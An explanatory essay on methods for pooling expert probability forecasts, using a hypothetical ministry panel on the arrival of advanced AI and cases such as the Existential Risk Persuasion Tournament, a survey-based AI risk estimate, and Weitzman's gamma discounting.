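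The linear pool tends to do better when the outcome is one that few forecasters expected. If five forecasters had given the Olympiad result probabilities of 30%, 10%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the linear pool would be 8.7% (log score 2.4), the geometric pool 3.3% (3.4) and the median 2% (3.9). But four surprises in the same direction are a poor basis for choosing a rule, because any rule that gave higher probabilities would have done better on them.

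The same tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

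### From three years to a century

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, so this comparison may have missed a modest link. Even so, the ministry has no evidence here for giving A more weight than E, or the reverse. The large gains from weighting in the Metaculus and ForecastBench tests may therefore not extend to a forecast that runs to 2100.

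Forecasters can also do well on three-year questions by ignoring the tails. That is less likely to work over a century, because a ban, a war or a new approach to AI has far more time to make the current trend irrelevant. The tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend formula.

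The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, reports that the superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and the AI experts, just five people, gave it 9%. If the answer is no, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure over the experts' will rise by a factor of only 1.09. The same groups gave 75% and 87% for 2100, and the 2030 answer won't show which of those is closer.

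The ministry's own panel has the same problem. For arrival by 2030, the linear pool gives 15.2%, and the geometric pool gives 6.3% if the ministry replaces E's 0% with 1%. The odds in favour of the geometric pool would rise by a factor of 1.1 if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, and the odds in favour of the linear pool would rise by a factor of 2.4 if it has. Neither result would settle which rule to use. The experts' probabilities of "never" are even harder to test, because no number of years without the milestone could prove E right, although its arrival would prove E wrong.

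## How do a few extreme answers make a summary misleading?

The ministry can't wait for outcomes to show which rule to trust, but it can find out now how much each pooled figure depends on one person. It leaves out each expert in turn and pools the other four:

| Expert left out | Linear pool, 2030 | Linear pool, 2060 | Geometric pool, 2060 | Geometric pool, 2060, floor of 1% | Median pool, 2060 |
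|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.2% | 51.0% | 0% | 43.8% | 60% |
| A | 6.5% | 40.0% | 0% | 26.0% | 40% |
| B | 14.0% | 43.8% | 0% | 34.1% | 40% |
| C | 17.8% | 48.8% | 0% | 39.8% | 50% |
| D | 18.8% | 58.8% | 0% | 50.9% | 70% |
| E | 19.0% | 63.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% |

For 2030, A accounts for about two thirds of the linear pool, and leaving out any other expert changes the pool by less than four points. For 2060, the other experts' probabilities are closer to A's, and no expert accounts for as large a share.

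Expert E's forecast of 0% for 2060 makes the geometric pool 0%, and without E the pool is 69.8%. With a floor of 1%, the result still ranges from 26.0% to 69.8%. Averaging the experts' median dates gives "never" with E and about 2056 without E.

The median pool ignores how extreme A and E are, yet its range for 2060, from 40% to 70%, is wider than the linear pool's because the panel has a gap in the middle, with no probabilities between D's 20% and C's 60%. Trimming has the same weakness here because, with four experts left, dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves the middle two, so the trimmed pool equals the median.

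An expert whose removal changes the result a lot may still be right. If A knows something the others don't, 15.2% is a better forecast than 6.5%. But the ministry shouldn't describe 15.2% as what five experts believe, because most of it comes from A.

### A headline of 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran a contest for essays that might change its estimates of AI risk. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone invents AGI. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), estimated a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by AGI that escapes human control.

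The essay adapts a 2021 model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires several steps, all of which have to happen. Its author asked 42 readers of online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Pooling the answers to each step geometrically gave these figures:

| Step, once AGI exists | Pooled probability |
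|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gains access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

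The six figures multiply to 18.7%. When the survey asked directly for the probability of the whole chain, the pooled answer was 23.2%.

For the headline figure, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The products had a geometric pool of 1.6% and a plain average of 9.7%.

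Low answers have a strong effect on a product because high ones cannot offset them. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. The essay's author later reported that 19 of the survey's roughly 250 answers were below 10%, all from ten people. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each step, the geometric pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

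Uncertainty about each step lowers the estimate only in combination with the geometric pool. The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty seriously, but both figures use the geometric pool, the first on the separate steps and the second on the finished products. The linear pool gives 9.7% either way because the computer draws each step independently, which makes the average of the products equal the product of the averages, apart from sampling error. A commenter pointed this out, and when the author checked, multiplying the six averages gave 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation.

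### The coin and the bet

Another commenter objected with the example of flipping a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to flip next. One biased coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The probability that the second flip is heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is just under 10%.

This example did not count against the essay, which used the geometric mean of the odds, because that mean gives 50% here. The commenter then found an example without the symmetry. You flip a fair coin and a biased one, and you win if both land heads. The biased coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances, so your probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. The average is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.0%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who believed the 9.0% would expect to lose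 $11 and would turn the bet down.

A third commenter pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the essay's own simulations. If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, those alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, which is more than the essay's headline figure of 1.6%.

The author replied that they only weakly preferred the geometric pool and that the real mistake was relying on any single summary number. The essay compares this to a clothes shop ordering trousers for people with 1.97 legs because that is the average. In the comments, the author gave the example of a house whose yearly fire risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired it. A plan for a 10% risk suits neither case, so the owner should find out who did the wiring.

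That is a good argument for publishing the whole distribution, but it doesn't justify 1.6%. An owner who can't find out who did the wiring still needs a probability of fire to decide about insurance, and has to get it by averaging. It is also unclear whether the survey measured the same kind of uncertainty as in the house example. A respondent who is certain that a step has a 50% chance would write 50%, but so would one who thinks the step is equally likely to be almost certain or almost impossible.

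### One person's uncertainty and several people's forecasts

The coin examples show that a single person who thinks the world is one of several kinds has to average the event's probability over those kinds. Reporting the geometric pool instead contradicts that person's own beliefs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes its 5,000 results as the chances of living in various worlds, so the overall probability consistent with its figures is 9.7%.

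Forecasts from several experts can be treated as chances of living in different worlds only if the person pooling them thinks that one of the experts is right. Otherwise, the coin example doesn't rule out geometric pooling, and the essay could have defended a geometric pool for its 42 respondents. But it should then have kept each person's six answers together.

A commenter illustrated this with two imaginary respondents. Aida gives every step 10%, and Bjorn gives every step 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%, because almost every product now includes several of Aida's 10% answers. Mixing assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. For the real survey, the author's figures make it possible to separate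 the two choices:

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing cuts the linear pool by almost half and the geometric pool by about a third. Switching from the linear to the geometric pool cuts the estimate by a factor of six or seven. The 2.3% is a valid geometric pool of these people's answers, but the low answers pull it down much as they do the 1.6%.

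### Nine sensible answers and one absurd one

Averaging is safe in the coin example, but it would lose a reader money on the lottery described earlier, where a tenth person's answer of one in ten raises the linear pool to one in 100. The geometric pool is about one in 20 million, and the median is the correct one in 100 million. If the prize is $10 million, a ticket is worth ten cents, but at the linear pool's probability it would be worth $100,000.

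The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, so the problem must be the weights. Equal weights give the tenth person a one in ten chance of being right, which nobody who knows how lotteries work would accept. To keep the average below twice the true probability, the tenth person's weight would have to be less than about one in ten million. A ministry that pools forecasts with equal weights makes the same kind of assumption about A, although with much better reason.

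Leaving out one person at a time would expose the problem, since the linear pool falls by a factor of a million without the tenth answer. But the same check would also flag the tenth answer in the reply in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, where the tenth person has looked up the virus and is the only one who is right. The check can show that the pool depends heavily on one answer, but someone has to ask where that answer came from to learn whether it is any good.

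### Zeros in a tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its superforecasters and experts how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that some answered exactly 0%. These zeros made up five of the 157 answers for extinction from any cause, seven of 163 for AI, ten of 161 for nuclear weapons and nine of 159 for natural causes other than pathogens. Superforecasters gave all five of the zeros for any cause and six of the seven for AI.

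Grilo considers these zeros unreasonable, supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low", and leaves them out. This avoids a veto in the geometric pool but removes answers from one end only, and so raises the result. The first row below gives Grilo's figures for AI, as risks per year, and the other rows put the seven zeros back in:

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Linear pool, per year | Geometric pool, per year |
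|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Counted as one in a million by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0038% |
| Counted as equal to the lowest positive answer | 0.115% | 0.0023% |
| Taken literally | 0.115% | 0% |

The linear pool hardly changes, but it depends heavily on a few high answers. The highest answer, 3.19% per year, amounts to about 92% by 2100. It accounts for 17% of the linear pool of the positive answers, and the eight highest answers together account for at least 39%. The median positive answer, 0.0129% per year or about 1% by 2100, is roughly a ninth of the linear pool.

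The highest of these summaries is 22 times the lowest for AI and 179 times the lowest for natural causes. Yet Grilo points out that the forecasters differ from one another far more than the summaries do. Even without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, their answers for AI by 2100 range from about one in a million to 37%.

### A median between two camps

Neither a zero nor a 92% can move the median far, but the median fails in a different way when the answers form two clusters. In the same tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6% and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups then had four months to exchange arguments, with incentives to share their best ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither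 group materially changed the other's views.

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone in each group had given the group's median. A panel of 51 superforecasters and 50 experts would then have a median of 1%. Replacing one superforecaster with an expert would raise the median to 6%, but would raise the linear pool only from 3.48% to 3.52%. With 50 of each, the median would be 3.5%, which nobody on the panel had given. The published median would therefore depend on how many people of each kind the organisers had recruited, which has nothing to do with the risk.

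The real groups overlap, so a real median would change more gradually. But groups can also be much further apart than 1% and 6%. In the 2023 survey's curves for full automation, one group is near 0% and another is near 100%. With groups that far apart, the median can jump from one end of the scale to the other when a few people switch groups. Reporting each group's median separately would avoid this where the groups are known in advance, as in the tournament. It wouldn't show which group to believe, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk.

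### When the extreme answers should dominate

So far, control of a summary by a few answers has been a reason for suspicion, but in a well-known case from economics it follows from the question itself. Economists use a discount rate to compare future benefits with present costs. At a rate of r, £1 in H years is worth e^(−rH) pounds today, so at 4% a pound in 100 years is worth about 2p. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists about the right rate for projects against climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

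Weitzman averaged the discount factors e^(−rH) instead of the rates, and then converted the average back into a rate R(H):

e^(−R(H) × H) = average of e^(−rH)

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, give an example with two economists, one who says the discount rate is 1% and one who says it is 7%. Averaging their present values gives an effective rate that starts at 4.0% and falls to 2.8% after 30 years, 1.7% after 100 and 1.2% after 400. A pound received in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and 0.1p at 7%, so the 1% economist's answer makes up over 99% of the average.

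With n economists and a lowest rate of m, the average discount factor can't exceed e^(−mH), and it can't be below e^(−mH) / n, even if everyone else's factor is zero. Taking logarithms gives

m ≤ R(H) ≤ m + ln(n) / H

As H grows, the last term approaches zero and R(H) approaches m, no matter how many economists prefer a higher rate. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with a high discount rate care very little about the distant future, so their opinions have little effect on how the rule values it.

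The same mathematics applies to the far tail of a linear pool, which depends almost entirely on the slowest expert. An expert who thinks that a milestone arrives at a constant rate r gives a probability of e^(−rt) that it is still to come after t years, and this probability falls most slowly for the expert with the lowest r. If the ministry thinks that each expert might be right, this result is correct, because a long wait is most likely if the slowest expert is right.

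Even when the mathematics is correct, one strange answer can distort the result. If the raw survey answers were used, a single reply of −3% would make £1 in 400 years worth at least £75 today, whatever the other 2,159 economists said. Weitzman instead approximated the answers by a gamma distribution, which has no negative rates. Freeman and Groom fitted one to the positive answers and got 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for 30 years, 2.41% for 100 and 1.27% for 400. Low rates still dominate with the smooth curve, but the lowest answers no longer control the result.

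The rule also depends on what the economists meant. If their answers express ethical views about future generations, Freeman and Groom think the steep decline can be defended, although it remains contentious. If the answers are forecasts of one true future interest rate, the errors partly cancel and the average becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Even if the 2,160 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The estimated cost of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon would be a third of the estimate under Weitzman's method. Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* were divided over the same distinction between possible worlds and noisy forecasts.

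Christian Gollier instead averaged e^(+rH), the amount that £1 invested today would grow to. The highest rate then dominates, and the two economists' effective rate at 100 years is 6.3% instead of 1.7%. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, showed that the two methods agree once the probabilities are adjusted for how much an extra pound is worth in each possible economy. In their model, where a lasting shock determines the rate, the rate that both methods give falls towards the lowest value. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argued that no standard account of social preferences supports the unadjusted rule in general. An average of discount factors necessarily follows the lowest rate, but economists still have to debate whether to take that average.

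### Checks for a published figure

Anyone with the individual answers can run a few checks on a pooled forecast in minutes. For the example panel they give:

| Check | By 2030 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.2% | 51.0% |
| Range when one expert is left out | 6.5% to 19.0% | 40.0% to 63.8% |
| Top answer's share of the pooled probability | 66% | 37% |
| Bottom answer's share of the pooled probability that it hasn't happened | 24% | 41% |
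| Geometric pool with floors of 1% and 0.1% | 6.3% and 4.0% | 43.8% and 32.9% |
| All five answers | 0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 0%, 20%, 60%, 80%, 95% |

In a survey of thousands, leaving out one person rarely changes the result much unless their answer is as extreme as the −3% in Weitzman's survey or the 100 million years in the surveys of AI dates. Leaving out the top and bottom 5% or 10% of answers, first together and then separately, is more useful, as is leaving out a whole group such as the superforecasters. If dropping a tenth of the answers at each end multiplies the result by four, as in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, readers need to know that before they see the headline result.

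One share has to use the probability that the milestone arrives and the other the probability that it doesn't, because E's influence shows up only in the second.

The floor, the value that replaces any lower probability, matters for any method that uses log odds. An analyst should report results for at least two floors, a factor of ten apart, and say how many answers each floor changed. If the results differ by more than the effect the analyst wants to report, the main finding depends on the choice of floor. The analyst can use the same test for the year that replaces "never".

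Showing the full spread of answers takes the least effort and is the hardest step to replace. A histogram or a list of percentiles can show two clusters, a lone high answer or a pile of zeros. But percentiles alone can hide the zeros. If 4% of the answers are 0%, for example, the 5th percentile is still positive. The summary should therefore also give the number of exact 0%, 100% and "never" answers.

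## Which pooling rule suits which decision about preparing for AI?

Suppose the ministry can spend 10 on a safeguard, such as an emergency plan with trained staff. If the milestone arrives by 2030, the safeguard averts a loss of 100. Otherwise the money is wasted. If p is the probability of arrival by 2030, the safeguard saves 100 × p on average, so it is worth buying when p exceeds 10%.

The ministry is also considering a long project, a reform of professional training that pays off only if the milestone has not arrived by 2040. For this project, late arrival is as good as "never". The example panel gives these figures for the two decisions:

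| Rule, A to E | By 2030 | Buy the safeguard? | Not by 2040 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.2% | yes | 67% | about 2059 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 8.7% | no | 72% | about 2057 |
| Median pool | 5.0% | no | 70% | about 2053 |
| Geometric pool, floor of 0.1% | 4.0% | no | 87% | about 2085 |

The highest pooled probability for the safeguard is almost four times the lowest, and the 10% threshold lies between them, so whether the ministry should buy depends on the pooling rule. This is true only for prices between 4.0 and 15.2. At a price of 3, for example, the ministry should buy under every rule, and at a price of 20 it should buy under none.

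For the long project, the highest probability from any pooling rule is only 1.3 times the lowest. If the project returns twice its cost when it succeeds, it needs a 50% chance of success to break even, and every rule gives it more than that. The choice of rule would matter only for a project with a thin margin, such as one that costs 75 and returns 100.

The median year is a poor guide to either decision. The linear pool is the only one of the three rules under which the ministry should buy the safeguard, even though its median is later than that of the trimmed pool or the median pool and so makes the safeguard look least urgent. The ministry needs to know the probability for the date on which its plan depends, and the threshold above which the plan is worth its cost.

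### Why expected losses favour the linear pool

If A is right, buying the safeguard gains the ministry 40 on average (50% of 100, minus the price of 10). If B is right, it gains 10. If C, D or E is right, it loses 5, 9 or 10 respectively. The average of these five results is a gain of 5.2. The ministry gets the same figure if it first averages the probabilities to 15.2% and then calculates the gain. The two methods agree because an expected loss is proportional to the probability. No other rule in the table has this property.

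This also holds if the ministry is averse to risk. If it considers a loss of 100 more than ten times as bad as a loss of 10, it can enter the larger loss as more than 100. The expected value still rises in a straight line with the probability.

The median pool, by contrast, amounts to a majority vote, and only A and B are above 10%. The vote gives C's small expected loss the same weight as A's large expected gain.

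*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same case for decisions in general. It argues that if one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another a far smaller one, anyone who cares about such small risks should be far more interested in the possibility that the first expert is right, because almost all of the expected loss comes from that case.

A commenter suggested a more general rule of thumb, averaging on the scale in which the outcome you care about is linear. That scale is probability for bets and, the commenter thought, log odds for forecasts scored with a logarithmic rule. The essay's author objected that a proper scoring rule rewards the same answers as bets do. That is true of a single forecaster's own beliefs, but it doesn't settle how to combine several people's. Under the commenter's rule, averaging probabilities suits the ministry, because its losses are in money or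 lives rather than forecasting scores.

The calculation still assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right. If the ministry gave A a weight of less than about 8% and divided the rest equally among the others, the pooled forecast would fall below 10% and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying. Discussing whether A's view deserves at least this break-even weight would help officials more than a general debate about formulas.

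### What the aggregation theorems prove

Economists have also derived the linear pool from the Pareto principle, the idea that a group should not contradict a preference that all its members share. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (working paper 1993, published 1995) applied the principle to probabilities. If the group's probabilities must obey the laws of probability, and events can be divided as finely as one likes, the only rules that satisfy the principle are weighted sums of the members' probabilities.

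*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) proves a theorem about groups whose members differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. It requires the group to be indifferent between two choices if every member is, but only when the choices depend on events whose probability everyone agrees on. This condition is enough to make the group's probabilities a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and the group's values a weighted sum of the members' values.

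The proof for probabilities starts with an event that every member gives a 50% probability. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it too gives the event 50%. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that if every member's probability for one event lies the same fraction of the way between their probabilities for two others, such as a third, the group's must as well. Only a linear formula does this for all events.

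The logarithmic pool can change a probability on which all the experts agree. Suppose two experts both give a 50% chance of arrival by 2040. One puts 40% before 2030 and 10% between 2030 and 2040, and the other puts 10% and 40% on those periods. Both give 25% to arrival between 2040 and 2060 and 25% to anything later. The logarithmic pool of these four outcomes gives only a 44% chance of arrival by 2040. A group using this pool would therefore rather bet against arrival by 2040 than on it, even though both members consider it as likely as not.

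These results support the shape of the formula but don't determine the weights. The 2004 theorem requires only that the weights on beliefs sum to one. It allows one expert to have all the weight, and ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. Even without negative weights, a linear pool of the example panel's forecasts for 2030 could be anything from E's 0% to A's 50%.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

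The condition of Gilboa and colleagues is narrow because Mongin showed that a broader one generally leaves dictatorship by one member as the only solution, and sometimes leaves no solution. The broader condition requires the group to respect every shared preference, including those based on conflicting beliefs.

Gilboa and colleagues use the example of a duel to explain why the broader condition is unreasonable. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. But they can't both be right, and with their average values and average probabilities, the duel is worth −2 to the pair. They agree to fight only because they disagree about both who should win and who will win, and the two disagreements cancel out.

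Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a shared preference should count in such cases only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no single set of beliefs can make both men more than five-sixths likely to win.

A ministry could have the same problem if it asked its advisers to vote on a policy. One adviser might support a large public investment in AI because they expect a breakthrough soon and welcome it, while another might support it because they expect slow progress and want to keep it slow. The ministry can avoid this by asking its advisers only for probabilities and deciding for itself how bad each outcome would be.

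That doesn't remove every false agreement. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes people who all believe that Brexit will harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and told the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. At least one group is wrong about what the advisers said. Two AI experts might both say 20% by 2040 for reasons that contradict each other, and a ministry that sees only the numbers would take their agreement as confirmation.

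### Evidence that should combine

A more serious difficulty arises when the experts have different but compatible reasons. Suppose two experts both start from a 5% chance of arrival by 2030, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence and moves to 9%. Every averaging rule gives 9%, and at that probability both experts would advise the ministry not to buy the safeguard. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability to 15.7%, which is high enough that the ministry should buy it.

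Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem "complementary ignorance". People may agree on a choice only because each lacks what the others know. Averaging then hides the private information the group most needs. Pivato and Tchouante conclude that different rules for combining beliefs suit different contexts, and that a theorem about a group's values should not also determine its beliefs.

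Dietrich objects that the linear pool is not externally Bayesian, which can lead a group to depart from its own plan. Suppose the ministry decides now that if the milestone has not arrived by 2060, it will continue its AI programme only if the chance that the milestone ever arrives is above 50%. Updating today's pool for the milestone's absence gives 41.6%, so the ministry would close the programme, but averaging the same experts' new answers in 2060 gives 61.5%, so it would keep the programme open. Dietrich warns that such a group can't carry out stable plans, and that someone could change its decisions by delaying information.

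Dietrich proves that the only way to avoid such reversals, given continuity and a very weak agreement condition, is to average values linearly and pool beliefs geometrically. The theorem assumes that at least one outcome is possible according to everyone, on the grounds that no rational person rules out the truth. The example panel technically meets this assumption, because even A gives "never" 1%. But "never" is the only outcome that E considers possible, so the logarithmic pool gives it 100% and the ministry would never buy any safeguard. Its plans would avoid reversals, but they would be disastrous if E is wrong.

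For the early safeguard, inconsistency in 2060 seems the smaller problem. The ministry can reduce it by writing down in advance how it will change the weights. To address the loss of separate evidence, it would instead need to have the experts explain their evidence to one another before they give their final probabilities.

### Experts who exaggerate

An expert who knows how the ministry will use the answers may also misstate their own probability to influence the decision. Suppose A believes there is a 15% chance of arrival by 2030 and wants the ministry to buy the safeguard. An honest answer would make the linear pool 8.2%, below the 10% needed for the purchase. If A says 25% instead, the pool rises above 10%.

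With the median pool, A gains nothing by exaggerating because A's honest answer is already above the median. E can't lower the median by exaggerating either. An expert can change the result only by moving their answer across the median, which usually moves the result away from what the expert wants.

*Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) studies rules that protect a pooled forecast from this kind of pressure, and proves that under some combinations of requirements, the only rule that meets them all copies a single expert. The median pool protects against exaggeration, but it ignores how strongly A believes in early arrival. This trade-off seems worthwhile if the experts have a stake in the decision, and less so if they answer anonymously, before they know the threshold.

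### Report whether and when separately

Some decisions need more than one probability. The ministry might also consider an international treaty on advanced AI that, like the training reform, would take until 2040 to complete. The treaty is useful only if the milestone arrives after 2040, whereas the reform also pays off if the milestone never arrives. The linear pool's 67% chance of no arrival by 2040 combines a 38% chance that the milestone arrives later with a 29% chance that it never does, so the treaty is a little more than half as likely to pay off as the reform.

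A two-part report would show the difference by giving a 71% chance that the milestone ever arrives and, if it does, a 46% chance that it arrives by 2040. The median pool is less suitable here because it is inconsistent between dates. It implies a 60% chance that the treaty is useful, but the experts' own probabilities of that have a median of only 48%.

### Test the plan instead of the forecast

If the ministry can't settle on a pooling rule, it can compare the decisions that several rules lead to. Howerton and colleagues recommend this for epidemic planning, because choosing the single best rule matters less once planners know which decisions change with the rule. The ministry can also compare decisions across the five individual forecasts, without pooling them, to accept any plan that is worthwhile under all five and drop any that is worthwhile under none.

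*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) starts from a similar principle, on which decision theorists agree, and advises discarding any action if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. This would rule out an otherwise identical safeguard that costs 12. The hard part is choosing among the remaining actions, for which the paper sets out three criteria: maximising expected value, making the worst outcome as good as possible (maximin), and minimising the largest regret.

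An action's regret in a given case is the difference between its result and the best result any available action could have achieved in that case. If the milestone arrives by 2030 and the ministry has no safeguard, it loses 100 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 90. If the ministry buys the safeguard and the milestone doesn't arrive, its regret is 10. Minimax regret therefore favours buying. Maximin does too, because the worst loss is 10 with the safeguard and 100 without it.

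At a price of 60, buying is still the maximin choice, because it limits the worst loss to 60 instead of 100. But the minimax regret choice is now not to buy, because buying could cause a regret of 60, compared with at most 40 for not buying.

Infrastructure planners use the regret criterion under the name "Least Worst Regret". According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they like it because it is cautious and needs no probabilities. It also avoids a weakness of maximin, which looks only at each plan's worst outcome. If one scenario is a disaster under every plan, maximin picks the plan that does best in that scenario, even if that plan is only slightly better there and much worse in the others.

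Climate economists use minimax regret for disagreements that are hard to average. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) considers a set of climate models and discount rates. For each possible path of emission cuts, it finds the combination of model and rate that gives the largest excess cost over the best path for that combination. The planner then picks the path whose largest excess cost is smallest. This avoids the dispute over how to average the economists' discount rates. According to the review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), such methods help policymakers see which strategies are least sensitive to wrong assumptions, though the most common approach is still to vary the assumptions and see whether the results hold.

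But minimax regret has the drawback of ignoring how likely the experts think arrival is. If the ministry can only buy the safeguard or not buy it, the rule favours buying at any price below 50, as the ministry would if it thought arrival by 2030 was exactly 50% likely. The rule would favour buying at the same prices even if all five experts had said one in a million.

The ministry could still use the experts' forecasts by treating each one as a possible case and calculating the expected regret if that expert is right. The largest expected regret is then 40 for not buying, if A is right, and 10 for buying, if E is right. In general, this version favours the safeguard when its price, as a percentage of the loss it averts, is below the midpoint of the highest and lowest forecasts. Here the midpoint of A's 50% and E's 0% is 25%.

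B, C and D have no influence. If a sixth expert said 90%, the midpoint would jump to 45%, while the linear pool would rise from 15.2% to 27.7%. A ministry that turns to minimax regret because it distrusts extreme answers will end up relying only on those answers.

### Wait for a warning sign

The ministry might also spend a little now and the rest only if a warning sign appears, such as AI systems passing an agreed set of tests. Suppose the preparation costs 1, and the safeguard still costs 10 when the warning comes. Suppose too that the sign appears in time in half of the cases in which the milestone arrives by 2030, and as a false alarm in a tenth of the others. The average gains are:

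| Rule | Buy now | Buy only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Median pool | −5.0 | +0.3 |
| Geometric pool, floor of 0.1% | −6.0 | −0.1 |

Under the linear pool, waiting for the sign is almost as good as buying now. Under the other rules it is much better than buying now, and in the worst case it loses almost nothing. A ministry that can't agree on a pooling rule could therefore still agree to wait.

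The result depends on how reliable the warning sign is. If it appears in time in only a fifth of cases, the gain under the linear pool falls to 0.9, and the plan loses money under the other three rules. The ministry should therefore ask its experts about the sign's reliability as well as the date.

### Broad timelines

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord is sceptical of waiting for more certainty about dates. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. Ord also thinks uncertainty doesn't allow ministers to pick whichever credible date they like. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

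Ord's main claim is that lasting disagreement among experts should lead everyone to spread their own forecast widely. He says you "could do a lot worse" than a mixture (a linear pool) of three well-known experts' forecasts from 2023. Planning only for the most likely period isn't enough. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts will arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Under that forecast, a plan that assumes arrival in the next term has about a two in three chance of being wrong.

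The first of two pieces of advice is to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little in this way, while people who already work on AI risk may do it too much.

The second is to keep long projects going. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that AI that transforms the world has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have without that risk. Some long projects, such as founding a research field or an organisation, can also grow to be worth many times more than quick ones. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it will remain the best about half the time after allowing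 for AI arriving early.

On the example panel, the ministry's training reform would keep 67% of its value under the linear pool, so before that loss it would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as a quick alternative to beat it. Under the geometric pool with a floor of 0.1%, it would have to be worth 1.15 times as much. As Ord notes, the best option is often several times better than the second best, so a factor of 1.5 will often not change the choice.

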